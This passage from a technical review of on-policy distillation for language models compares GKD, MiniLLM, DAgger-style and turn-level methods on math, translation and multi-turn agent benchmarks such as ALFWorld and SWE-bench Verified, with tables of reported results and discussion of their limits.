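At λ = 0 the student trains only on fixed text, which people or the teacher wrote. At λ = 1 it trains only on its own text, and at 0.5 on an even mixture. D can be forward KL, reverse KL or a compromise called the generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD(β). JSD(β) compares the student's and teacher's distributions with a weighted average of the two, and it behaves like forward KL when β is near 0 and like reverse KL when β is near 1. GKD doesn't calculate how a change in the student would change the text the student writes. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this makes GKD more stable than MiniLLM.

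The GKD experiments used T5, a family of Google text models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77, 250 and 800 million. All the students first went through ordinary fine-tuning.

| Task and measure | Smallest student before distillation | Teacher | GKD's average gain, relative to standard distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (ROUGE-2) | 13.4 | 22 | 2.1 times |
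| English–German translation (BLEU) | 25.6 | 28 | 1.7 times |
| Grade-school math (accuracy) | 4.6% | 27.9% | 1.9 times |

The last column shows averages over student sizes with λ = 1. In the summarization test, a student trained on 5% of the articles, without human summaries, beat students trained with standard distillation or ImitKD on all the articles and their summaries. Sampling from the student roughly doubled the compute needed to train on the math problems.

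The best divergence depended on the task. A JSD close to forward KL worked best for translation, and forward KL did well on math. Reverse KL was clearly better for following general instructions, perhaps because it keeps the student's output focused on the instruction's main intent.

### One update, token by token

The version of on-policy distillation (OPD) that developers now commonly use estimates reverse KL from the tokens the student generated. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one update as follows.

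1. The student writes a response to a prompt, sampling each token from its own probabilities.
2. The teacher reads the prompt and the response in a single forward pass. At each position, this gives the probability that the teacher would have assigned to the student's token. The teacher writes nothing itself.
3. Each token y<sub>i</sub> gets a reward A<sub>i</sub> = log p<sub>teacher</sub>(y<sub>i</sub>) − log p<sub>student</sub>(y<sub>i</sub>), where both probabilities depend on everything before the token.
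4. Training minimizes the sum of −A<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>student</sub>(y<sub>i</sub>), with the rewards held constant. Tokens with a positive reward become more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

Suppose a problem says that Ana has 12 apples and buys 9 more, and the student's answer begins "12 × 9".

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
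| 12 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| × | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The multiplication sign receives nearly all the penalty. The "9" gets a small positive reward even though it belongs to a wrong calculation, because after "12 ×" the teacher would probably have written "9" too. Thinking Machines Lab gives a real example in which a small Qwen3 model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from it.

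In this version the reward for a token covers only that token. Under MiniLLM's sums, before its corrections, the "12" would have received 0.12 − 3.00 + 0.05, or about −2.8, a heavy penalty for a later mistake. Over many samples these misplaced penalties average out, but they make training noisier. Thinking Machines Lab notes that counting later tokens would be more correct mathematically, but it found no improvement when it did. Ignoring later tokens also lets training use partial responses, which take less compute to generate.

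### What reverse KL leaves out

The student can't learn from a low score for "×" which token to write instead. Suppose that after "12" the student gives "×" a probability of 0.6, "−" a probability of 0.3999 and "+" only 0.0001. Among 256 responses that start with "12", the chance that at least one continues with "+" is about 2.5%. Until one does, the student gets no reward for the right token. According to Song and Zheng, penalizing a sampled token pushes up the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Penalizing "×" therefore mostly raises the score of "−", which is also wrong.

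Calculating reverse KL over the whole vocabulary hardly helps, because "+" would have a weight of only 0.0001 in the average. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it would push the student toward "+" immediately. GKD with forward KL can therefore teach new tokens on the student's own text. Song and Zheng describe a hybrid, AOPD, that uses rewards by default and adds the teacher's most likely tokens wherever the reward isn't positive. Developers who use plain reverse KL usually train the student on the teacher's text first, so that the relevant tokens have a reasonable probability before OPD starts.

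Reverse KL also favors one way of doing a task over several. Suppose the teacher solves half of its problems by algebra and half by trial and error. A small student can copy the algebra perfectly, but on each trial-and-error solution the gaps between its log-probabilities and the teacher's add up to an extra 3. If the student keeps the even split, the reverse KL for whole responses is 1.5. If it gives up trial and error entirely, the reverse KL falls to 0.69, and it is lowest when the student uses trial and error about 5% of the time. Neglecting the method adds so little to the reverse KL because, as *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, reverse KL puts little direct penalty on parts of the teacher's distribution that the student never explores.

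In this example, MiniLLM's rewards would push the student toward algebra, because they penalize the token that begins a trial-and-error solution for the errors that follow. Rewards that cover only a single token wouldn't do this. The student could then match the teacher's even split between the two methods at the point where they diverge, and so keep choosing trial and error, which it can't carry out.

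### Which parts of DAgger's guarantee carry over

DAgger's expert supplies its own action as the label, so the student can learn an action it would never have tried. In the common form of on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores the student's token. ImitKD with single-word targets and GKD with forward KL are closer to DAgger.

Ignoring a token's effect on later states departs less from DAgger than it seems to, because DAgger also scores each state separately. DAgger's bound accounts for the damage an error does in later states through recoverability.

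The part of DAgger's argument that carries over is the link from small errors on the student's own states to good performance. It even has a simple form for KL. The per-token reverse KLs on the student's own text add up to the reverse KL between whole responses, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns this into a limit on the difference in success rates. For responses of T tokens with an average reverse KL of κ per token,

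$$\big|\text{success}_{\text{teacher}}-\text{success}_{\text{student}}\big|\le\sqrt{T\kappa/2}.$$

With κ = 0.0002 and 1,000 tokens, the student's success rate is within 32 percentage points of the teacher's. The bound holds even when the student can't recover from its mistakes. But the same inequality holds for a cloned student if κ is the forward KL on the teacher's text, so the inequality alone gives OPD no advantage on pass-or-fail tasks. Any advantage must come from how small training makes each kind of KL, and the two KLs can differ widely when the student is too limited to match the teacher.

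In practice κ is far too large for the bound to be of much use. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) measured reverse KL on text that a student had written before OPD began, and found that it still averaged 0.448 per token after 40 training steps. At that level the bound exceeds 100 percentage points by the fifth token.

DAgger's other main result, which guarantees that at least one student has low error on the states it visits, doesn't carry over to OPD. The proof requires convexity, which neural networks violate, and OPD usually discards each batch instead of retraining on all past data as DAgger does. Lin and colleagues point out that updates on fresh batches have comparable guarantees, but again mainly for convex losses. With reverse KL on sampled tokens, training can also stall if the student never writes the right token. Unlike the expert in DAgger's theory, a real teacher may give poor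 guidance on a badly confused response.

### Qwen3's results

OPD became prominent through Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team trained its smaller models in two phases. The student first learned from the teacher's responses, then wrote its own and trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on them. The teacher was one of two larger models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. In a comparison that Thinking Machines Lab reproduces from the report, OPD and reinforcement learning both started from a student that had completed the first phase:

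| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then OPD | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

AIME'24 has 30 problems from a high-school math competition, and GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions. The Qwen team averaged the AIME scores over 64 attempts per problem, which removes most of the random variation from sampling. Still, with only 30 problems, OPD's 6.8-point lead over reinforcement learning amounts to about two problems.

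The tenfold saving in GPU hours is more impressive, but it is weak evidence about compounding error, because reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own responses and so should also reduce covariate shift. OPD's lead must come from something else, most likely the teacher's knowledge and the feedback on every token. The gain from 55.0% to 74.4% could partly reflect less compounding, but the table doesn't include a student trained on the teacher's responses for another 1,800 GPU hours.

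### The Thinking Machines experiments

Thinking Machines Lab tried to fill this gap later in 2025. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought the model to 60% on AIME'24. It then compared ways of raising the score to 70%. On-policy distillation took about 150 steps and 77,000 prompts, with four responses per prompt.

| Training | AIME'24 | Teacher's operations | Student's operations | Saving |
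|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fine-tuning, 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> | |
| More fine-tuning, to 2 million prompts (extrapolated) | about 70% | 3.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | baseline |
| Reinforcement learning (the Qwen team's run) | 68% | not given | not given | about 1 time |
| OPD | 70% | 8.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 8.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 9 to 30 times |

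The saving is 9-fold if the teacher's answers for fine-tuning already exist, and 30-fold if the developer has to generate them. The OPD figures include the teacher's scoring in both cases.

Thinking Machines Lab did not run the baseline with 2 million prompts. It saw scores rise by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the number of prompts and extended that line, which implies about 4.3 points per doubling. If the true figure were 5 points, 1.6 million prompts would be enough, and the saving would shrink to between 7 and 22 times. The savings also leave out the initial fine-tuning, which both methods need. With that included, they come to about 3.4 times if generating the teacher's answers is not counted and 4.4 times if it is.

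The two routes also had different teachers, QwQ-32B for fine-tuning and Qwen3-8B for OPD. Thinking Machines Lab found Qwen3-8B to be a slightly better teacher than Qwen3-32B, though the table counts the compute for the 32-billion-parameter model. Part of OPD's advantage might therefore come from a more suitable teacher. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text can also bring a model well above 70%. Thinking Machines Lab cites an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 that scored 86%, though its developers didn't say how many prompts they used.

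Another of the lab's experiments isolates the effect of feedback density much better. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. OPD reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. Both methods trained the model on its own responses, so the states can't explain the difference. OPD used 50 to 100 times less compute in total, because it needed fewer steps and also works with shorter responses and smaller batches. This was an easy case for OPD, since the base model could already produce everything the teacher did.

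OPD worked even with a single math prompt. The student trained for 20 steps, on 256 responses to that prompt per step, and roughly matched its teacher on AIME. What it learned from those 5,120 responses must have carried over to problems and states it had never trained on.

The lab also used OPD to reverse forgetting. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score on following instructions from 85% to 79%. OPD with the original model as the teacher brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the document score rose further, to 41%. Ordinary fine-tuning could not restore instruction-following. Even fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on the model's own responses made it worse at following instructions. The lab attributes this to each finite batch shifting the model slightly, so that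 its earlier responses gradually become off-policy data.

### Separating feedback density from the student's own states

*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) distinguishes OPD from cloning by the text it trains on, and from reinforcement learning by how much feedback each response receives. But cloning from sampled text also gives less feedback than OPD, because the student sees one target token instead of the teacher's more informative probabilities. An experiment has to hold the amount of feedback constant to measure the effect of training on the student's own states.

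Lin and colleagues did so in 2020. These are BLEU scores on German-to-English translation for one of their students, whose teacher scored 35.2:

| Text the student trained on | One target word per position | Teacher's full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Teacher's translations | 33.1 | 34.8 |
| Mixture of human and student translations | 34.4 | 35.4 |

Switching from the teacher's translations to the mixture added 1.3 points with one target word and 0.6 with full distributions. Replacing the single target word with the full distribution added 1.7 points on the teacher's translations alone. Both changes helped, but much of the gain that a simple comparison would credit to the student's own states came from the denser feedback of full distributions. The benefit of those states also depended on the amount of data. On a translation task with 4.5 million examples,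 ImitKD and cloning with single-word targets tied at 25.5, but with one twenty-fifth of the data, ImitKD led 19.0 to 17.9.

GKD's tests also keep the density of feedback constant, because the teacher supplies full distributions at every λ. Students with λ = 1 generally beat those with λ = 0 on all three tasks. On math, accuracy rose steadily with λ once at least a quarter of the text came from the student. However, the student generated new text at every step, while the fixed math data consisted of about 5,300 worked solutions. Over 40,000 steps with 32 examples each, a student with λ = 0 saw each solution about 240 times, so some of its disadvantage could come from memorizing them.

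*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) is the most direct test so far. It varied the source of the text, the direction of KL and the learning rate independently, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on science, medical and arithmetic problems. With forward KL, students trained on the teacher's text did about as well as students trained on their own. Reverse KL was much more sensitive and worked better on the student's text. A comparison between cloning and OPD that used reverse KL throughout would therefore exaggerate how much training on the student's own states matters in general.

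In the same experiments, training on the student's own text did help on harder versions of Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The benefit appeared with both kinds of KL. Harder puzzles probably need longer solutions, so less compounding of errors would produce this result, but so would better generalization for other reasons. The advantage didn't reliably persist after later reinforcement learning.

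*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) also found that the source of the text mattered little. When it combined the skills of several specialist teachers in one student, well-tuned off-policy methods did about as well as OPD. One reason may be that students generalize between states better than the worst-case theory allows. In *Teaching a Moving Student*, a student trained on its latest responses also moved closer to the teacher on prefixes it had written before training, and the average KL fell from 0.774 to 0.448. By then, the student had become less likely to write 99% of those prefixes.

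If training on the student's own text reduces compounding error, its advantage should grow with the length of the response. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in translation. All their methods did worse on longer outputs, but ImitKD's lead was largest there. Both ImitKD and the cloned student it was compared with used one target word per position, so denser feedback can't explain the result. This is the clearest evidence from single responses that on-policy training reduces compounding error, although it comes from small networks translating sentences.

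Gu and colleagues measured the extra error that builds up because a model continues from its own text. This error kept growing throughout the response in students trained by standard distillation, but stopped growing after about 150 tokens in the MiniLLM student. MiniLLM also switched from forward to reverse KL, so training on the student's own text may explain only part of the difference. *DistillLens* (2026) reduced the same kind of error without training on student text, by also matching the teacher's and student's intermediate layers, though on-policy methods still gave better results overall.

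Another experiment suggests that the early part of a response matters most. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained only on the openings of the student's responses. On math benchmarks and tasks outside math, this matched full OPD with 2 to 47 times less training compute. A short opening written by the teacher also made the student much more likely to reach the right answer. It seems that a bad start can ruin a response, as the idea of compounding error implies. But a student trained only on openings gets no practice at recovering late in a response, so on these tasks OPD probably helped mainly by preventing early mistakes.

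## On-policy distillation in experiments with multi-turn agents

When a student model solves a math problem, it generates all the text after the prompt. An agent's history also contains the environment's output, so one bad command can fill the history with pages of irrelevant text. An agent's mistakes can also change the environment. If it overwrites a file, it has to restore the file before continuing, whereas a model writing a proof can ignore a wrong line.

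Weak students also tend to fail before they reach the states they most need to practice. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ALFWorld, the text-based world of household chores. It succeeded in 0.24% of its attempts and on average used all 30 turns allowed. A teacher that scores such attempts gives a lot of feedback on aimless searching and almost none on partly completed chores.

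OPD also has practical obstacles. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collect for Coverage, Replay with Evidence*, found that plain OPD was ineffective when the student, Qwen3-8B, and its coding teacher used different formats for tool calls. They had to fine-tune the student on some of the teacher's sessions first. OPD can also require a lot of compute and interaction with the environment. One of their runs on software repair took about 310,000 actions and 7.5 hours on 32 GPUs for only 60 training steps.

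### DAgger for coding agents

Li and colleagues adapted DAgger, the 2011 algorithm in which an expert labels the states the student reaches, to software repair. Their students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion. The training tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests. Training had five rounds:

1. In each of 512 sessions, a random draw before every turn decides who acts. The teacher acts with probability 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the last three.
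2. Whoever acts, the teacher also writes the turn it would take in that state.
3. The developer drops sessions that end without a patch and trains the student to predict the teacher's turns, using the ordinary cloning loss.

Unlike in the original DAgger, each round trains only on its own batch. Because the teacher writes its own turn, the method also works with closed models that don't expose their token probabilities.

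The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that people have checked for clarity. An agent resolves an issue if its patch passes hidden tests. Li and colleagues used 466 issues because the software for the other 34 would not build on their system.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
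| OPD | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from cloning. OPD adds 0.5 points for the smaller student and 2.8 for the larger one, or about 2 and 13 more issues solved. DAgger beats cloning by 4.4 and 6.4 points, or about 20 and 30 issues. Reinforcement learning barely helped, perhaps because these students seldom solved a task and so seldom got a reward. It also used only 293 training tasks.

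The cloned students had less data than the others. Li and colleagues kept only the teacher sessions that passed the tests, which left 684, while the other two methods collected up to 2,560 sessions. When they compared the methods at equal numbers of training samples, on 100 of the benchmark's issues, the 4B clone peaked at 20% and DAgger reached 26%. This makes the amount of data a less likely explanation for the gap, but doesn't rule it out if the clone's extra samples were repeats of the same 684 sessions.

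OPD was at a disadvantage early on. The untrained 4B student submitted a patch in only 52% of its test sessions, so dropping sessions without a patch probably removed a large part of OPD's first batch. After about 3,000 samples, OPD had reached 13% on the 100 issues and DAgger 20%.

Even in the last round of DAgger, the student took only 40% of the turns, so the chance that it took five in a row from any given turn was about 1%. The training sessions therefore contained scattered student mistakes that the teacher could soon fix, and hardly any long stretches in which the student was lost. DAgger's theory calls for training on the states the student reaches when acting alone, and this experiment fell well short of this. Its success suggests that a few student turns per session may be enough, or that something else about the method helped.

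To check for covariate shift, Li and colleagues had the 4B students attempt 100 SWE-Gym tasks and measured each student's per-token reverse KL from the teacher in the states the student reached. The behavior-cloned student's divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. The DAgger student's divergence stayed near 0.10 after the initial drop. The clone's later rise is consistent with covariate shift, where it fits the teacher's sessions more closely while diverging from the teacher in its own. Overfitting to the 684 training sessions could also explain the rise, but it would make the clone diverge from the teacher on new teacher sessions too. The published comparison covers only the states the students reached, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

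Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.7 assign a cause to each failure. Among sessions that ended without a patch, 44.3% of the OPD student's were stuck in repetitive loops, against 30.5% for cloning and 22.7% for DAgger. But the 4B OPD student failed to submit a patch in only 1.5% of cases, or about seven sessions, so these percentages amount to about three looping sessions for OPD, three for cloning, and two for DAgger. The failures among submitted patches are more informative because each method had more than 300. About 71 of the clone's patches failed because of syntax or runtime errors, compared with 62 for OPD and 52 for DAgger. For all three methods, the most common failure was a patch that ran but didn't solve the issue. That may mean the student didn't understand the bug, which practice at recovering from mistakes would not fix.

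### Letting the teacher finish the session

The row in which the student starts and the teacher finishes follows an idea Lauffer and colleagues tested in 2025. In their version, the student works alone until a randomly chosen turn between 0 and 30. The expert then takes over with the same history, rewritten in its own format, and isn't told that another model wrote the first part. Training uses only the expert's turns from sessions whose final patch passes the tests. DAgger can't filter its labels this way, because the expert's suggested turn often isn't carried out.

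The 32-billion-parameter student, which learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, started at 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Training on 3,000 complete expert sessions raised its score to 36.0%. When about a third of those sessions were replaced with 961 in which the expert took over from the student midway, the score rose to 40.0%, which is 20 more of the 500 issues solved than with complete expert sessions alone. This is one of the better comparisons between cloning and a partly on-policy method, because the amount of data was nearly equal and both kinds of session had to pass the tests. In early experiments, training on either kind alone gave worse results than combining them.

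Small changes to the training method could cancel the benefit. When the student also trained on its own turns in the sessions that the expert completed, it scored 31.8%, almost the same as its starting score. The expert may have succeeded in those sessions despite the student's turns. Leaving 45 repetitive sessions in the data, under 4% of the total, lowered the score to 36.4%. A comparison between cloning and an on-policy method can therefore depend on how carefully each team cleaned its data.

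### Whose history, and whose words

In Li and colleagues' experiment, OPD and DAgger differed both in which model acted and in which model wrote the turns the student trained on, so we can't tell from the results which difference put DAgger ahead.

Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, varied the two separately. Their teacher was a copy of the student that also received written hints about the task, such as general strategies and common mistakes. The student had to learn to act as if it had the hints. They trained three models with 8 or 14 billion parameters on four kinds of task: answering questions with tools, office work, ALFWorld chores and WebShop purchases. All versions got the same number of training examples, with forward KL as the loss. Averaging their success rates over the 12 combinations of model and task gives this result:

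| | Teacher writes the current turn | Student writes the current turn |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's history | 75.0% | 74.6% |
| Student's history | 77.1% | 68.9% |

The untrained models averaged 18%. The top left cell is close to behavior cloning, but the teacher supplies full probabilities instead of single tokens. Having the teacher write the turn after the student's history, as in DAgger, added 2.1 points and gave the best result in 10 of the 12 combinations. Fully on-policy training was the worst in all 12 and averaged 6 points below the version closest to cloning. Reverse KL gave much the same pattern.

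Gao and colleagues looked for the reason in the training examples. More than 80% of the student's histories contained an earlier uncorrected mistake, compared with 14% to 19% of the teacher's. The student's histories therefore gave the teacher many more chances to demonstrate a correction, but only if the teacher could write the turn itself. When it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command, the share of sensible continuations from the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 80% to 56%.

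The researchers also tested trained 14-billion-parameter students by starting them from the same 100 flawed histories per task. The training method that combined student histories with teacher-written turns led to the most corrected errors and the most completed tasks. The method closest to cloning beat fully on-policy training when students started tasks from scratch, but did only about as well from the flawed histories. This is direct evidence that a student trained on its teacher's sessions can do well on ordinary tests but lose that advantage after an error.

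Fully on-policy examples worked best as part of a mixture. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an equal mixture of all four kinds of examples beat the best single kind by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Putting most of the teacher-only examples early in training and most of the fully on-policy ones late worked even better. Late in training, the student presumably makes fewer mistakes, so its unfinished turns are easier to continue well.

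When a teacher is made by giving a model hints, its quality depends on those hints. In *Beyond Timestamps*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher copy short descriptions of skills that a search had selected for each task. On ALFWorld, learning from this teacher alone raised a 3-billion-parameter student only from 22% to 28%, while reinforcement learning reached 75%. A weak student has more successes to learn from on ALFWorld than in software repair, which may be why Li and colleagues' experiment found the opposite ranking.

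Hou and colleagues compared student and teacher histories on much longer tasks, with a larger model as the teacher. Their software sessions averaged 85 turns. They also used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that an agent answers by searching a collection of documents. In *prefix replay*, the student writes one turn after a stored teacher history and the teacher scores that turn, but it is never executed. Online OPD uses histories from the student's own sessions. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

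| Training | Qwen3.5-9B, software | Qwen3.5-9B, research | Qwen3-8B, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 53.2% | 42.5% | 10.8% |
| Cloning | 54.7% | 46.1% | 17.6% |
| Prefix replay | 53.7% | 45.9% | 17.1% |
| Online OPD, one turn per session | 57.7% | 47.1% | 20.3% |
| Online OPD, all turns | 56.3% | 47.2% | 18.7% |
| CARE-OPD | 59.5% | 49.6% | 23.0% |
| Teacher | 67.2% | 57.8% | 43.0% |

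Prefix replay and one-turn online OPD both have the teacher score one turn that the student wrote. The main difference is that the history before that turn comes from the teacher in prefix replay and from the student in online OPD. Online OPD scored 4.0, 1.2 and 3.2 points higher. Prefix replay did no better than cloning, so scoring the student's turns didn't help when the histories were the teacher's. This is the cleanest evidence from long agent tasks that covariate shift hurts a student's performance, though the comparison is imperfect because replay also reuses a fixed pool of sessions while online OPD keeps collecting new ones.

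Gao and colleagues found the opposite for turns that the student wrote, where the student's histories did almost 6 points worse than the teacher's. Either of two differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Hou and colleagues used a larger, separately trained teacher, which may handle a student's confused history better than a copy of the student can. Gao and colleagues' tasks were also shorter, with limits of 15 to 32 actions, so a clone had less time to drift away from the teacher's states.

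CARE-OPD, Hou and colleagues' method, combines stored sessions with some student mistakes. In a tenth of the sessions, the student takes the opening turns before the teacher takes over. After each session, the teacher uses the outcome to select the 40% of its own turns that mattered most, such as a diagnosis or a correction, and the student trains only at those turns. A filter also discards the student responses on which the teacher is least confident.

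On software tasks with Qwen3.5, adding student openings to plain replay raised the score from 53.7% to 55.1%. Adding the filter raised it to 57.1%, and choosing which turns to train on raised it to 59.5%. Choosing the turns alone added 3.6 points, while training on a random 40% of turns added nothing. CARE-OPD beat fully online training even though its histories came mostly from the teacher, and it took 3.0 hours instead of 7.5. On these tasks, the choice of turns seems to matter at least as much as letting the student supply the history.

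### Controlling how deep the student goes

Other teams have tried to keep a weak student from compounding its mistakes early in training, because they think a teacher's scores become less reliable late in a bad session. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the student to one turn at first and adds another every two training steps. In a second version, the teacher replays the opening of a session it completed successfully, and the student takes over for the last turn, later for the last two, and so on until it handles the whole session.

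The gains on ALFWorld were large. Reinforcement learning had brought the 7-billion-parameter teacher to 85.7%. A 3-billion-parameter student started at 7.9% and reached 32.1% with cloning, 65.7% with plain OPD and 81.4% with the better version of TCOD. A 7-billion-parameter student reached 54.3%, 75.4% and 86.4% with the same three methods. With a general-purpose teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student collapsed to 0.3% under plain OPD but reached about 24% with TCOD. A 4-billion-parameter student did not collapse, and TCOD improved its results by less than 2 points on average across three kinds of task.

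Other teams did not see this collapse. Li, Zheng and colleagues trained a student of the same size with plain OPD, also from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, and it reached 23.6%. In *TurnOPD*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.7-billion-parameter student that completed no chores. Plain OPD raised its score to 83.0%, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher that was trained on ALFWorld with reinforcement learning and scored 90.8%. A student that initially completes no tasks can therefore still learn from its own attempts, at least on tasks of up to 30 turns with a good teacher, because improving its early turns gives it better states to practice on later.

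Guided-OPD, the method of Li, Zheng and colleagues, gives whole turns to the teacher at random, like DAgger. The teacher's share falls from all turns to none over the first 80% of training. On turns the student takes, the loss is reverse KL, and on the teacher's turns it is forward KL. Averaged over ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, success rose by about 4 points over plain OPD for each of three students:

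| Student | Plain OPD | TCOD | Guided-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 11.3% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.1% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| 4 billion | 21.1% | 23.1% | 25.4% |

The teacher's own average was 27.7%. The teacher had to be withdrawn gradually for the method to work. When its share stayed at 25%, 50% or 75% throughout training, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate was 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8%, no better than with plain OPD. The student's partial-credit scores rose as the teacher's share increased. Li, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the student learned to reproduce the teacher's intermediate steps but not to recover without help. Yet the coding students did well with a teacher that always took at least 60% of the turns. One difference is that the coding teacher also wrote its own version of the turns the student took, so each student mistake came with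 a demonstration of what to do instead.

Zhou and colleagues used measurements to choose the session length. On ALFWorld, the deepest third of the turns that they could reliably measure contributed only 3.6% to 4.5% of the training loss, because few sessions last that long and because student and teacher differ most in the first turns. TurnOPD ends sessions at a turn limit long enough for 80% of the student's successful sessions, and gradually gives late turns more weight in the loss. With the 1.7-billion-parameter student, it raised ALFWorld success from 83.0% to 86.3% and cut training from 4.4 hours to 1.9. Shorter sessions alone accounted for nearly all the time saved and left success at 82.8%. The accuracy gain came from the new loss weighting, which brought the student to 85.1% with full-length sessions. On questions that require several searches, TurnOPD saved a third of the time but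 scored slightly below plain on-policy distillation, at 47.2% against 47.8%.

These methods did much worse when another team tested them. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, Zhao and Yu (2026) compared plain OPD with Guided-OPD and the first version of TCOD under one protocol, using two teachers, four students of 2 to 8 billion parameters and the same three environments. Averaged over the 12 combinations they tested, plain OPD reached 38.2%, TCOD 38.3% and Guided-OPD 38.1%, up from 24.2% before training. TCOD beat plain OPD in seven combinations and Guided-OPD did so in six, about what chance would produce.

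Zhao and Yu trained each combination only once. They were also promoting their own method, which first retrains the teacher to give better scores and averaged 52.0%, so they may have put less effort into tuning the competing methods. They did not include students below 2 billion parameters, where TCOD had reported its largest gains. For larger students, though, their results suggest that limiting depth or gradually withdrawing the teacher brings little reliable improvement. Shorter sessions can still be worthwhile because they save time.

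### How much of the teacher's ability the student gains

The next table shows how much of the initial score gap between student and teacher each method closed. It includes only the studies that tested cloning and reported a teacher score.

| Student and task | Student's start → teacher | Cloning | Plain OPD, all turns | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 3B, ALFWorld | 7.9% → 85.7% | 31% | 74% | 95% |
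| Wang and colleagues, 7B, ALFWorld | 9.3% → 85.7% | 59% | 86% | 101% |
| Hou and colleagues, 9B, research | 42.5% → 57.8% | 24% | 31% | 46% |
| Hou and colleagues, 9B, software | 53.2% → 67.2% | 11% | 22% | 45% |
| Hou and colleagues, 8B, software | 10.8% → 43.0% | 21% | 25% | 38% |

On household chores, OPD passed on most of the teacher's ability, and far more than cloning did. On software and research tasks, plain OPD closed less than a third of the gap to the teacher, and even the best method closed less than half. The two groups of tasks differ in much more than length. The household chores, from ALFWorld, come in a few types and use a small set of commands, so a small model can probably learn everything they require. Repairing an unfamiliar codebase takes broad knowledge of programming, which a model is unlikely to learn in 60 training steps.

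A teacher's success rate doesn't always indicate how much a student can learn from it. In one of Zhao and Yu's teacher-student pairings, the 30-billion-parameter teacher completed only 2.9% of WebShop purchases, yet OPD raised a 4-billion-parameter student from 15.5% to 24.7%. The teacher may have failed through a recurring error that ruined whole sessions, while still assigning higher probability to sensible words at most individual steps. With the same teacher, however, an 8-billion-parameter student fell from 23.6% to 20.3%.

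Results can differ as much between research teams as between methods. Hou and colleagues and Li and colleagues both trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-Gym tasks with the same coding teacher and the same agent software. Hou and colleagues got 17.6% with cloning and 18.7% with plain OPD, while Li and colleagues got 23.4% and 26.2%. Hou and colleagues allowed the agent more turns and a longer history, and the two teams also prepared the student differently and trained it for different amounts. A gain of 3 or 4 points within one setup may not carry over to another.

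Few of the experiments measured how much results vary between training runs. Hou and colleagues trained each method three times, and their scores typically varied by about one point or less. Li and colleagues give a single score for each method. Gao and colleagues tested each trained student three times, and Zhou and colleagues averaged over the last checkpoints of a run, but neither practice measures variation between training runs. On 466 issues, random variation alone could easily shift the difference between two agents by 2 points, so OPD's lead of 0.5 points over cloning for the 4B student is no evidence of an advantage. DAgger's leads of 4.4 and 6.4 points are probably real. The students were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters and in most cases fewer than 10 billion.

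According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The absolute benchmark scores are therefore a poor measure of how well these students would repair unfamiliar software. Comparisons between methods are more reliable, because the methods start from the same model and face the same faulty tests. They could still mislead if one method is better at bringing out fixes the student has memorized, or if the teacher has memorized fixes and passes them on through its scores.

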